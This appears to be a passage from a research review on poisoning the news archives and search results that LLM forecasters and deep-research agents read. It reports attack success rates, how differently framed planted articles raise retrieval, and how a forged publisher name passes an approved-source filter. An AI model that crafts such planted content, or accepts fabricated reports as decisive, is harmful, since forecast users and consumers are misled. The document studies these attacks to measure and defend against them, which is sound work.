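Results varied more between question platforms. The table below covers the standard Qwen forecaster, with five planted articles and an attacker who wants "yes". The net shift is the shift beyond what neutral articles produced. The constant forecast gives every question on a platform the same probability, equal to that platform's share of "yes" outcomes.

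| Platform | Questions | Resolved "yes" | Reversal rate | Net shift | Clean Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 334 | 12% | 74% | +0.19 | 0.242 | 0.106 |
| Manifold | 89 | 20% | 79% | +0.17 | 0.259 | 0.160 |
| Metaculus | 57 | 23% | 58% | +0.13 | 0.275 | 0.177 |
| INFER | 20 | 15% | 88% | +0.16 | 0.285 | 0.128 |

Metaculus questions were the hardest to shift. Lu and Zhang point to the questions' longer horizons and more detailed resolution criteria, which make a news report less likely to seem decisive. That is plausible, but with at most 57 eligible forecasts, the 58% figure has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. The INFER figure is based on even fewer questions. INFER had the highest reversal rate but a smaller net shift than Polymarket, so the two measures rank the platforms differently.

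### Subtracting the effect of neutral articles

Extra documents of any kind pushed these small models towards "yes", roughly in proportion to their number, so Lu and Zhang also ran the same questions with five neutral articles on the topic, written under instructions to give both outcomes equal weight. After they subtracted the effect of these placebo articles, five planted articles still shifted forecasts by 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the setup. The average over the four platforms was about 0.18 for the standard Qwen forecaster and an attacker who wants "yes". Most of the movement therefore came from what the planted articles reported.

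The one-article result has no such control, because the placebo always used five articles, but the other figures allow a rough estimate of the net shift. The raw shift with five articles should lie between the +0.13 for one and the +0.27 for ten. Since the net shift with five was about 0.18, the five neutral articles can account for at most about 0.09. If each contributed equally, one neutral article would account for less than 0.02, which leaves a net shift of about 0.11 for one planted article. That is just above a threshold of 0.10, so anyone running a benchmark with this threshold should test a one-article placebo before reporting that one planted article is enough to reach it.

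These results don't include a reversal rate for the placebo. The 12% noise floor accounts for random changes between runs, but not for the upward shift from adding an extra document, which could move some forecasts from just below 0.5 to just above it.

### The invented Tether bankruptcy

Lu and Zhang list the questions with the largest shifts, including whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025. Tether issues a cryptocurrency that it promises to redeem for dollars. The prediction market gave insolvency a probability of 0.09, and the clean forecast was 0.15. After reading five planted articles, the forecaster answered 0.95. Tether did not become insolvent, so the squared error on this question rose from 0.02 to 0.90.

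The planted articles raised the forecast odds of insolvency from about 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85) to 19 (0.95 / 0.05), a factor of about 108.

One of the articles, dated 5 February 2025, reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy after its reserves had fallen by half. The forecaster's mistake was to believe this report. Its forecast of 0.95 was reasonable for anyone who believed it, because a genuine report of that kind would almost settle the question. Even if every real insolvency produced such coverage, a factor of 108 is justified only if fewer than about one in a hundred solvent companies attracts the same coverage. The forecaster had no grounds for assuming this about an archive whose crawler does not vet what it collects.

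It also had no grounds for treating the five reports as independent. Five independent reports would each have needed to multiply the odds by only about 2.6 to produce the same total, which is modest for a report of a bankruptcy. But one attacker had written all five, so together they deserved little more weight than one. Treating them as independent is the "corroboration illusion" in the paper's title.

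A careful reader would also notice signs that the article was invented, such as a quote from a leading financial analyst named Jane Doe, of XYZ Investment Bank. The quote may never have reached the forecasting model, because the pipeline first condenses each article into at most eight bullet points. This summary keeps the article's claim but can easily drop the details that make it look suspicious.

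Attacks towards "no" could be just as strong. On a question about whether the director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*, four planted articles lowered the forecast from 0.95 to 0.15, which divides the odds by the same factor of 108. The outcome was "yes". These cases are extremes. The average net shift with five articles was about 0.2.

The Tether question also shows a weakness in the placebo, because its neutral article reported subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly a billion dollars, both of which make insolvency more likely. Subtracting the effect of an article like this understates an attack towards "yes" and overstates an attack towards "no". One example can't show how common the problem is, but human raters could check a sample of neutral articles for evidence that favours either outcome.

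### Why the better-calibrated forecaster moved further

The second Qwen forecaster was told that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. It was also told to treat single-source reports sceptically and to depart far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. Planted articles moved its forecasts further than the standard version's, even though these instructions should have protected it and it was better calibrated when nothing was planted.

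Lu and Zhang trace this to its stricter relevance filter, which removed genuine articles faster than planted ones. The attacker writes planted articles to bear directly on the forecasting question, so they get high relevance ratings, while most genuine articles only touch on it.

In a hypothetical example, a standard filter keeps five planted and five genuine articles, so half the articles the forecaster reads are planted. A stricter filter might keep the same five planted articles but only two of the genuine ones, which would raise the planted share to 71% even though the attacker had published nothing more.

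The same filter probably helped calibration. Extra documents pushed these models towards "yes", and most of the questions resolved "no", so reading fewer documents reduced this bias. A developer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the filtered one, even though it is easier to manipulate.

The new instructions may also have contributed, because they encourage the model to respond to exactly what the attacker supplies. A planted article presents concrete developments as confirmed, and five of them don't look like a single-source report. This version changed both the instructions and the filter, so comparing it with the standard version can't show how much each contributed. Forecasts moved further when the planted share was larger, which supports Lu and Zhang's explanation, although the share also depends on how much genuine news there was.

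### Poor accuracy and easy reversals

Without any planted articles, the three forecasters had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.250. Answering 15% to every question would have scored better, at about 0.127. The standard Qwen forecaster, at 0.250, did no better overall than answering 50% every time, and it did worse than that on every platform except Polymarket.

A forecaster could not have known the exact base rate in advance, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives a Brier score of about 0.059 for the best AI system on ForecastBench's market questions in spring 2026. That system answered different questions and had access to market prices, which Lu and Zhang's forecasters lacked, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, the small models are far less accurate than the systems people would pay to use.

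Inaccuracy affects the reversal rate because it changes where forecasts start. The market put the football club Nice's probability of winning the French league at 0.01, while the clean forecast was 0.25. Four planted articles raised the forecast to 0.85, multiplying the odds by 17. A forecaster that started from 0.01 and responded just as strongly would have ended at about 0.15, well short of a reversal. On long shots like this one, a more accurate forecaster could respond just as strongly to planted articles and still have a lower reversal rate. The Tether forecast would have reversed even from the market's 0.09, since multiplying the odds by 108 raises that probability to about 0.91.

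Search also seems to have affected these models differently from larger ones. In the GPT-4 version of the pipeline, Halawi and colleagues found that retrieving news improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186, and that the system did better with at least five relevant articles. Lu and Zhang's models became worse calibrated when given news. Model size may explain the difference, but news can also mislead for other reasons. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news sometimes made language models' forecasts less accurate, partly because the models overweighted rumours and the latest events.

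The large shifts are harder to reconcile with the work of Yuan and colleagues, who tested small models from the same Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found that they responded too little to genuine news. The type of news may explain the difference, since a model can underreact to ordinary news and still accept a report that seems decisive. Yuan and colleagues gave each model a short snippet from a single article, which they had matched automatically to a forecaster's comment and which might contain little information about the outcome. Lu and Zhang's models read up to ten summaries, several of them from articles that the attacker had written to support one answer.

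Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models might be less easily swayed by planted articles. Early evidence suggests that size alone does not prevent planted articles from shifting forecasts. Zhang and Stadie used frontier models and describe their results as agreeing with Lu and Zhang's on the effect of a single article and of adding more.

### Articles that nobody published

Lu and Zhang added their articles to the search index in their computer's memory and never published them, so the 84% retrieval rate applies only to articles already in the index. A real attacker first has to get the crawler to collect the planted articles.

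According to its documentation, Common Crawl's *news crawl*, the crawler finds articles through news sites' feeds and sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of a site's pages. It starts from a list of known sites. Replying to KP (2016) in *News Crawler seed list*, Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel said the list then held about 6,000 feeds from 3,000 sites, taken mostly from a public web directory. The list may have changed considerably since, but an article on a site the crawler doesn't follow would still never enter the archive, however well it matched the question.

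Timing also matters, because the test treats an article as available from the moment the crawler captures it. If a question appears on Monday and the forecaster answers it on Friday, an article published on Wednesday can affect the forecast only if the crawler reaches it within two days. Researchers could estimate this delay without publishing anything false by recording how long the crawler takes to collect genuine articles from different kinds of site.

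## A test on frontier models and the designs of two leading forecasting systems

Lu and Zhang's forecasters were small and inaccurate, so their results don't show whether better systems are harder to shift. In November 2026, Zhang and Stadie tested the same kind of attack on five recent models from large AI developers and on their reconstructions of the AIA and Grok designs. After reading a single planted article, the models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had initially gone against what the attacker wanted. The two multi-agent designs found the article in about nine out of ten runs, while a forecaster that searched once found it in about one in six.

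### Questions, articles and systems

The 183 stock questions are about a company's return over one or five days, sometimes after an economic announcement, or the gap between two companies' returns. The 308 prediction-market questions cover sport, politics and economic releases, and come from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi, a US prediction market. On most of these 308, the attacker's target was the less likely outcome according to the market price.

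Language models that took no part in the forecasting wrote one planted article per question. The stock articles reported an invented event, such as a large fine from a regulator, without giving a share price, so the forecaster had to work out the effect on the shares. The market articles could include figures and invented quotes but could not state the outcome.

A stock article entered the test only if it moved the forecast of a separate screening model in the intended direction. This raises the measured reversal rate because it removes unpersuasive articles. An attacker who can only publish content could screen drafts the same way with any public model, so the test doesn't assume abilities that such an attacker lacks.

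The experiments tested the attack on eight forecasters. Five are simple systems that differ mainly in how they search, and most of them read five passages and forecast once. A sixth runs a hybrid search and forecast eight times and reports the median. The other two are the AIA and Grok designs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash ran in every experiment on stock questions, and Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in some of them. An AIA-style forecast cost about $0.26 in model fees, compared with $0.003 for a simple one. This may be why the multi-agent designs answered only 100 of the stock questions under forced placement and 60 with their own retrieval.

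### When the model has read the article

For the forced placement test, Zhang and Stadie put the planted article first among the five passages that the simple forecasters read. The reversal rates for each model were:

| Model | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
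| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

Some of these reversals are noise, especially for stocks, where the noise floor was 17%. On market questions, about 5% of forecasts reversed when the article was in the archive but the forecaster had not found it. Subtracting these rates leaves an effect of about 65 percentage points for stocks and 69 for market questions, so the article's effect on market questions is at least as large, even though their raw reversal rate is lower.

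The subject of the question made a bigger difference than the model. The article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics and 83% of those about economic releases, but only 51% of those about sport. This may be because few believable news items can settle a match beforehand, whereas a report that a candidate has withdrawn can nearly settle an election question. A genuine article in the same position also changed the predicted side less often on sports questions (about 7%) than on all market questions (17%).

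The planted article changed the predicted side on 52% of market questions, three times as often as the genuine one. For stocks, the planted article changed 64% of decisions and the genuine one 22%. The median stock forecast moved by 1.0 percentage points of return after the planted article and by 0.2 after the genuine one. Adding any new document therefore explains about a third of the changes. The rest come from what the planted article reported and how directly it addressed the question.

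Many of the clean stock forecasts were close to zero, so a small shift could change their sign. In one set of 41 questions, 68% fell below the thresholds that Zhang and Stadie had set in advance for a move worth acting on, such as 1.5% over five days. These small forecasts do not explain the result, because one article still reversed about 76% of the 83 clean forecasts that opposed the attacker and were large enough to act on.

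For the market questions, the study reports how often forecasts changed sides but not how far the probabilities moved. It therefore does not directly show how many articles would shift a forecast by 0.10, and its results cannot extend Lu and Zhang's curve for the average shift.

The article had less effect on longer-range forecasts. Zhang and Stadie used ForecastBench questions about 37 companies' share prices 7 and 30 days later. In the simple forecasters, the reversal rate fell from 72% at 7 days to 54% at 30. It fell from 53% to 38% in the AIA design and from 95% to 39% in the Grok design, although the last figure has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Some decline is reasonable, since a month leaves more time for other events to outweigh the reported one. The article was equally recent at both horizons, so these results don't show how long a shift lasts after publication.

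Zhang and Stadie describe all five of their models as frontier models, but the results may not hold for stronger ones. A related test suggests that a more capable model is not automatically safer. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put fabricated news directly into the feed of a trading agent, which ran mostly on older and cheaper models, and changed 62% of its decisions. Five of their strongest attacks changed 45% of decisions by GPT-5, a reasoning model, about the same as for the older GPT-4o. Capability helps a model detect text that contradicts its training data, but a report of an invented event from last week usually doesn't. A stronger model could still do better by looking for confirmation elsewhere, but a new test is needed to show whether it does.

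### How often a search finds the article

In the retrieval tests, how often forecasters found the planted article depended mainly on the search method. Across all 183 stock questions, the four simple forecasters that relied on dense retrieval found it in 2% to 4% of runs. The hybrid search found it in 15%, because keyword matching and reordering favour a text about the exact company and event in the question. The hybrid rate varied from 7% to 29% across the four periods, depending on what other news there was.

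The multi-agent designs found the planted article far more often than a single hybrid search did. On the 60 stock questions that all three systems answered, the article reached at least one of the AIA design's ten agents in 88% of runs and at least one of the Grok design's eight forecasts in 90%, while the single search found it in 17%. On the market questions, the single search found it in 28% of runs and the AIA design in 92%.

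Repeated searching is enough to explain this. It helps these designs find useful news, but it also makes them more likely to find planted news. If each search had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, 12 searches would find it 89% of the time. Ten agents with up to six searches each can make 60 in total, so their searches must overlap heavily, or exposure would be close to 100%.

The 90% figure comes from archives of a few thousand passages, where a planted article faces much less competition than on the web. For market questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, the single search found the planted article in only 5% of cases, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. The same articles reversed 88% of opposing forecasts under forced placement. Exposure on the open web could therefore be much lower for heavily covered subjects.

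### Why exposure does not translate directly into reversals

For a forecaster that searches once, exposure and the reversal rate after reading predict the end-to-end result well. The single hybrid search found the article in 17% of runs on the 60 shared stock questions. Across all 183 questions, 76% of opposing forecasts reversed when it found the article and 20% when it did not:

0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30

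The observed rate was 33%, of which the article caused only about 10 percentage points.

The same calculation fails for the multi-agent designs on stock questions. The AIA design had an exposure of 0.88 and a reversal rate of 0.54 under forced placement, so at least 48% of opposing forecasts should have reversed even without noise, but only 33% did. The table compares this minimum with the observed rate for both designs.

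| Questions | AIA design, predicted minimum | AIA design, observed | Grok design, predicted minimum | Grok design, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 48% | 33% | 84% | 41% |
| Sport | 27% | 22% | 28% | 26% |
| Politics | 62% | 63% | 75% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 55% | 46% | 57% | 57% |

The two tests define exposure differently. Under forced placement, every agent reads the article, which appears at the top of its first search results. With own retrieval, a run counts as exposed if at least one agent finds the article. Suppose ten agents each forecast a return of +1%, and reading the article moves an agent's forecast to −3%. If one agent reads it, the average falls only to +0.6%. The average turns negative only if at least three agents read it.

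The prediction is much more accurate for the market questions, and almost exact for politics. This is probably because most agents found the article there, since a two-week archive holds fewer reports about one local election than about a large listed company. That explanation is a guess, because the published results do not include the share of agents that read the article in each run. A test of a multi-agent forecaster should report both that share and the share of runs in which any agent read the article.

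On stock questions, the AIA design and the single search both had a reversal rate of 33%, but noise accounts for less of the AIA design's rate because averaging ten forecasts removes much of it. When the eight-forecast median system was run twice with nothing planted, it reversed only 9% of opposing forecasts. If noise alone would reverse a similar share in the AIA design, the article caused about 24 of its 33 percentage points, compared with 10 for the single search.

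In the table, the Grok design was easier to manipulate than the AIA design, and much of that gap comes from the models used in each. Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA design with the three main models and the Grok design with Grok 4.20. With the three main models in both, forced placement reversed 54% of opposing forecasts in the AIA design and 60% in the Grok design. With Grok 4.20 in both, the rates were 96% and 93%, about the same as for one Grok forecast on its own.

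With the three main models, the multi-agent designs offered some protection, since the simple forecasters reversed 80% of the time on the same questions. Most of this protection came from each agent reading more. An agent in the AIA design sees the planted article among about 22 passages instead of five, and its decision changed in 39% of cases, compared with 60% for a simple forecaster. Averaging the ten agents lowered the rate only to 34%, because under forced placement they had all read the same false report. How the agents are connected may matter more than how many there are. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, fabricated news changed 9% of decisions when a hierarchy of agents made them and 74% when the agents debated as equals.

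Planted items can also be retrieved often but have little effect if they are not persuasive. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted altered news every day while an agent traded Bitcoin over 60 days of 2023 market data. Altered items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but its decision changed on only 27% of the days. With a competing method, altered items made up 73% of what the agent retrieved, and its decision changed on 15% of the days. The 69% and 73% figures are shares of retrieved items, so they are not comparable with the share of runs in which a forecaster reads at least one planted article.

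Liu and colleagues' attacker was also stronger than one that can only publish content, because it learned which earlier attempts had changed a decision and could alter the agent's instructions. The effect was still small, probably because the method subtly changed genuine news instead of inventing decisive events. Zhang and Stadie found a similar difference. Genuine articles with one fact changed reversed 32% of opposing stock forecasts, while wholly invented articles reversed 74%.

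### Eight copies and four framings

Publishing more copies of the same story made the hybrid search only slightly more likely to find it. With one article in the archive, the search found it on 21% of 75 stock questions. With the article and seven paraphrases, it found at least one of them on 28%. If each copy had had an independent 21% chance of being found, that figure would have been about 85%. The copies were so similar that a search that missed one usually missed them all.

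Articles that framed the same invented event in different ways had much higher exposure than articles that repeated one framing. On 44 questions, exposure was 25% with one article, 25% with four that shared its framing, and 59% with four framed differently, for example as a story about company earnings or about the wider economy. Four independent chances of 25% would give 68%, so the different framings worked almost like separate attempts. Each matched a different kind of search that a forecaster might make about a share price, though none shared more words with the question than the original article did.

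This also helps explain why the multi-agent designs found the article so often. Ten agents searching in their own ways are more likely to run a search that matches it, just as planting several differently framed articles makes a match more likely.

End-to-end reversals rose from 26% with one article to 42% with four framings. The formula predicts a rise of about 19 percentage points from the extra exposure, 0.34 × (0.76 − 0.20), and the observed rise was 15. With only 44 questions, the margins of error on the two reversal rates overlap widely, so the rise in exposure is much better established than the rise in reversals.

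Lu and Zhang's reversal rate, by contrast, rose steadily as the number of articles increased, up to ten. This is partly because their articles used eight editorial angles, including analysis, exclusives and regional reactions, which made them more like the different framings than the paraphrases.

Lu and Zhang's forecasters could also keep more articles, up to ten, and their search already found most of the planted ones, so the model could read several together. Zhang and Stadie's single search had only five places, so extra planted copies could displace one another. Zhang and Stadie's curve therefore mainly shows the chance that a forecaster reads any planted article, while Lu and Zhang's mainly shows the effect of reading more of them. In Lu and Zhang's study, the average shift reached +0.39 when planted articles made up at least three quarters of those the model kept.

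Larger models may respond less to this repetition. When Zhang and Stadie forced three versions of the same event into the five passages, the planted text reversed 76% of the confident opposing forecasts, the same share as one article did. A sound forecaster would also give three reports with one origin little more weight than one, but it would not trust the first so readily. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), most of the effect also came from the first planted document. Models that read ten search results accepted a false claim 88% of the time when one result was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

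A cost curve measured on one forecaster may therefore not apply to another. If a system reads only five passages from one search, a second planted article adds little unless it matches searches that the first would miss. When a system already finds nearly everything, a new framing can do little to increase exposure, and the effect of another article depends on whether the model treats it as new evidence. Nobody has yet measured how frontier models respond to several articles that each report a different invented event in support of the same outcome.

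### Two articles that contradict each other

An attacker may want to make a forecast useless instead of pushing it in one direction. Zhang and Stadie tested this by placing two planted articles with opposite implications in the same text, expecting the models to become more cautious. On 41 stock questions, 68% of forecasts were too small to act on when nothing was planted. That share fell to 30% with one planted article and was still only 31% with two opposing articles.

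The second article did take away the attacker's control over the forecast's direction. Forecasts agreed with the first article 86% of the time when it appeared alone and 44% when the opposing article appeared beside it. With both articles present, forecasts were nearly twice as large as the clean ones, so the models usually followed one article or the other instead of treating the two as cancelling out.

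The order of the articles also mattered. In one example, a forecaster predicted a five-day return of +0.6% for Texas Instruments before anything was planted. The forecast rose to +4.0% when an invented supply contract came before an invented antitrust lawsuit, and fell to −6.5% when the order was reversed. The effect was smaller across all 41 questions, where putting an article first raised the share of forecasts that agreed with it by about nine percentage points.

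The forecasting instructions may have contributed to the lack of caution. They told the model to give a single number, with no option to report a range, and never to refuse. A forecaster that believed both stories might have expected a large move in an uncertain direction, but it could express that doubt only by bringing its number closer to zero. The models could have done so, and they had also been told that the evidence might be unreliable. A test that asked for a range would show whether they recognise the uncertainty but can't report it in a single number.

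The AIA design did only slightly better. Its agents chose different sides, so their forecasts partly cancelled out when averaged. With two opposing articles, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 54% with one and 76% with none.

The average directional shift would miss most of this damage, because large moves towards the attacker's side offset large moves away from it. A benchmark that covers this attack also needs to report the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

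### Doubts that do not reach the forecast

The models had little basis for rejecting the planted articles. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the planted articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. Since one passage in five was planted, only about a third of the flagged passages were fakes. In a real archive, where planted articles are much rarer, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. The models could still detect some signs of fabrication, since they identified the fake 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, but a real forecaster would not have that information.

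The models also rarely raised doubts about the invented event while forecasting. In the simple forecaster with hybrid search, they cited the event as a reason for the forecast in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in 6%. In the multi-agent designs, the agents cited it as a reason in about four fifths of individual explanations, and the AIA agents questioned it in about 4% of theirs.

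Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model with eight billion parameters also usually cited a misleading article when its forecast followed it. They inserted one such article into the text for each of 489 questions and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On 81% of questions, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it. On another 15%, the reasoning cited the article but the forecast did not follow it. On only 2.5%, the forecast followed the article and none of the model's three answers cited it.

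Written reasoning reflected the influence of genuine articles less reliably. In 23% of the cases where Sarfati and colleagues removed a genuine article and the forecast changed by more than 0.05, the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The two percentages use different denominators, so they don't prove that models leave out the influence of real news more often than the influence of fakes. They do suggest that an operator who reads the reasoning would usually learn which planted article had moved a forecast, but would seldom find a warning that the article might be false.

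The AIA design's supervisor came closest to giving such a warning. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that a single news-wire report was the only source for the event or that no other coverage mentioned it. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, and doubts about sourcing tend to lower that confidence. Its forecast replaced the average in 10 of 300 runs under forced placement and in 15 of 180 under own retrieval. In 11 of those 15 runs, the replacement moved the forecast further towards the planted article, which the supervisor's own searches had also returned.

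## Whether the prominence of a source matters

A well-known source could help an attacker in three ways. Searches may return the article more often, the forecaster may give it more weight after reading it, or the article may get through a filter that only allows approved publishers. Placing an article on a prominent site usually costs more, so anyone measuring cost needs to know which of these advantages the extra money buys. Each published test covers only part of the question, and most concern product recommendations or factual disputes rather than forecasts.

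### The same articles under different publishers

Lu and Zhang tested whether a publisher's prominence affects how far planted articles shift a forecast. They changed only the publisher's name, labelling the same articles as coming from major news wires, obscure domains, or the outlets that appear most often in their archive. The average shifts towards "yes" were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. These differ by far less than the margin of error on the main result, about 0.015, so they are indistinguishable.

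The paper concludes that the forecaster ignores where an article comes from, but the source label may never have reached the forecasting model. The published instructions for condensing articles into bullet points ask for specific details that would help a forecaster and don't mention the publisher. If the summaries dropped the publisher's name, the test shows that this pipeline discards the source, but not how the model would have weighed it. For an operator running this pipeline, the result is the same under either explanation, because a famous label gained the attacker nothing. The result may not hold for a system whose agents read whole pages with the site's name at the top.

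The model also rarely had to choose between sources. On the 1-to-6 relevance scale, the planted articles scored 5.8 on average and the genuine ones 3.4, which suggests that few genuine articles addressed the question as directly as the planted ones. A publisher's name might matter more if a news wire and an obscure site disagreed about whether a company had gone bankrupt.

The label also could not affect retrieval, because the search compared each question only with an article's title and opening text. It did matter for a list of approved publishers. The list checks the name but not the content, so a false name was enough to get past it.

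### When two sources contradict each other

Models do respond to a source's standing when they can see it and another source disagrees. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models, including the Qwen2.5-7B model that ran two of Lu and Zhang's three forecasters. Each model read two tables about a fictional person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one fact, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to a source:

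source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

A positive value means that naming the sources moved the model towards answer A. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position. They also invented all the newspapers, agencies and people, so that a model's bias for or against a real outlet could not influence the result.

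Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Qwen2.5-7B can therefore use a source's prominence, which makes it more likely that Lu and Zhang's result came from the pipeline or from the lack of direct contradictions.

Repetition overcame this preference. When two social media users gave the same fact in separate tables, every model preferred their version to a government agency's. This moved the preference by 34 percentage points, and repeating one user's table moved it by about 30. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still preferred the agency's version. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. On a task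 like this, an attacker could make up for an obscure source by publishing the same claim repeatedly.

Experiments with real brands also find strong preferences, which *Whose Facts Win?* could not measure because its sources were fictional. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language models, especially large ones, favour some sources over others, and that these preferences are similar across models. Telling the models to disregard them had little effect. An operator who wants a forecaster to judge reports only by their content may therefore need to remove the sources' names, which would also remove useful information about reliability.

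### Invented authority in product recommendations

Chen and colleagues tested authority in a different sense with their SearchGEO framework. They ran 13 models on 308 cases each, 44 clean and 264 under attack. They asked the models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the product or service the attacker had chosen. The three most successful attacks replaced one or more of the top search results with planted pages.

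| Attack | Planted pages | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | One page from an invented institution or expert | 14% | 0–27% |
| Apparent agreement | Three pages of different types that support the product separately | 25% | 0–73% |
| Authority with a citation chain | An invented authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37% | 0–75% |

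Authority seems to add to the effect of agreement, since the last two attacks in the table both use three pages. But the pages in the citation chain also refer to one another, and the test can't separate the effect of those references from that of authority. The chain raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 2% to 30%, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more vulnerable to apparent agreement.

A further test on Gemini 3 Flash gives little sign that authority helps on its own. A single page from the apparent-agreement attack succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 27% for the forged authority in the main test. The texts differed and each figure rests on only about 44 cases, so the gap may be due to chance. Adding distinct sources, unlike repeating one, had a much clearer effect, raising the success rate to 55% with two and 77% with three.

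Copies of a single source were much less effective here than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the models had to choose between two facts about something fictional, with no other information. Gemini 3 Flash also had genuine search results and could recommend an established product. It wrote a full answer, whereas Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single answer letter, without any reasoning.

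Chen and colleagues also moved the three planted pages within the search results. Apparent agreement succeeded in 77% of cases with the pages at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, differences that were not statistically significant. But in Lu and Zhang's study, the shift was 0.26 when a planted article ranked first and 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower. Only Chen and colleagues controlled rank directly, and their result suggests that a shortage of genuine news may explain Lu and Zhang's pattern better than rank does, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

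### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed a label and kept the text the same. Chen and colleagues changed the text, adding invented credentials, academic formatting and a plausible web address. The rules of their study forbade impersonating real institutions, so no model could have learned to trust these sources in training. A successful attack therefore shows that a page can persuade a model by looking authoritative. It does not show how much the name of a real, respected outlet would add.

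A source's authority may also matter more for recommendations than for forecasts because the two tasks call for different kinds of support. An unknown product needs someone to vouch for it, while a report that a well-known company has filed for bankruptcy gives the forecaster a reason to change its estimate whoever published it. However, nobody has compared the two tasks using the same models and sources.

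The software around the model can also change the effect of authority. When Chen and colleagues ran three of the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, forged authority succeeded 32 percentage points more often on Gemini 3 Flash, but 11 points less often on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 9 points less often on MiniMax M2.7. A single figure for how much authority affects a model's output would therefore be misleading without a description of the system.

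### From recommendations to forecasts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in SearchGEO's 264 attacked cases, although its answer moved noticeably in the attacker's direction in 3% of them. When Zhang and Stadie showed the later Claude Sonnet 5 a planted article, it reversed 75% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article, far above the noise floor they measured on other models.

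In Zhang and Stadie's test of single passages, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every planted passage as fabricated, but it also flagged 68% of the genuine ones, the highest false-alarm rate among the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly suspicious in SearchGEO, where it described planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. Suspicion is enough to defeat an attack on a product question, because the model can recommend something else. A forecaster has to give a number, so suspicion protects the forecast only if it also reduces how far the planted content moves that number.

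The two Claude results don't prove that the task caused the difference between them, because the model versions, planted texts and success measures also differed. They also don't show that the newer version is easier to manipulate, because neither study tested both versions.

GPT-5.4-mini accepted apparent agreement in only one of SearchGEO's 44 product and service questions, but when Chen and colleagues used the same type of attack to promote fabricated add-ons for AI agents, the model recommended them in 17 of 18 cases. Even within the main test, forged authority succeeded in 2% of cases about finance and 24% of those about law or consumer technology. How easily planted content changes a model's product recommendations is therefore weak evidence of how easily it would change the same model's forecasts, and vice versa.

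### How often searches return user-edited pages

The forecasting experiments can't show whether prominence helps an article get retrieved. Lu and Zhang's search compared only text, and Zhang and Stadie's planted articles named no real outlet. Web search engines also use information about the site, such as how many links point to it. On the open web, the same article could therefore be retrieved often from one site and almost never from another.

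*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The study tested five of them on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, and counted pages from eight sites where users write the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. These sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved. They made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4%, or three citations, in OpenAI's. Gemini's and OpenAI's agents show only the pages they cite, so OpenAI's may have retrieved many more pages from these sites without citing them.

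Searches repeatedly returned the same pages for different questions on a topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Someone who adds text to such a page doesn't have to make a new page rank well, because the search engine already returns the existing one.

To test this without publishing anything, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added text to a page before the agent read it. They promoted an invented product or service with about 13 words, added to the short extract that a search engine shows for each result. The open agents came across the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. In 38% to 51% of those runs, the report mentioned the invented name. For the agent called Co-STORM, the end-to-end rate was

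0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

This is the exposure formula with no term for unexposed runs, because the invented name appeared only in reports by agents that had received the altered text.

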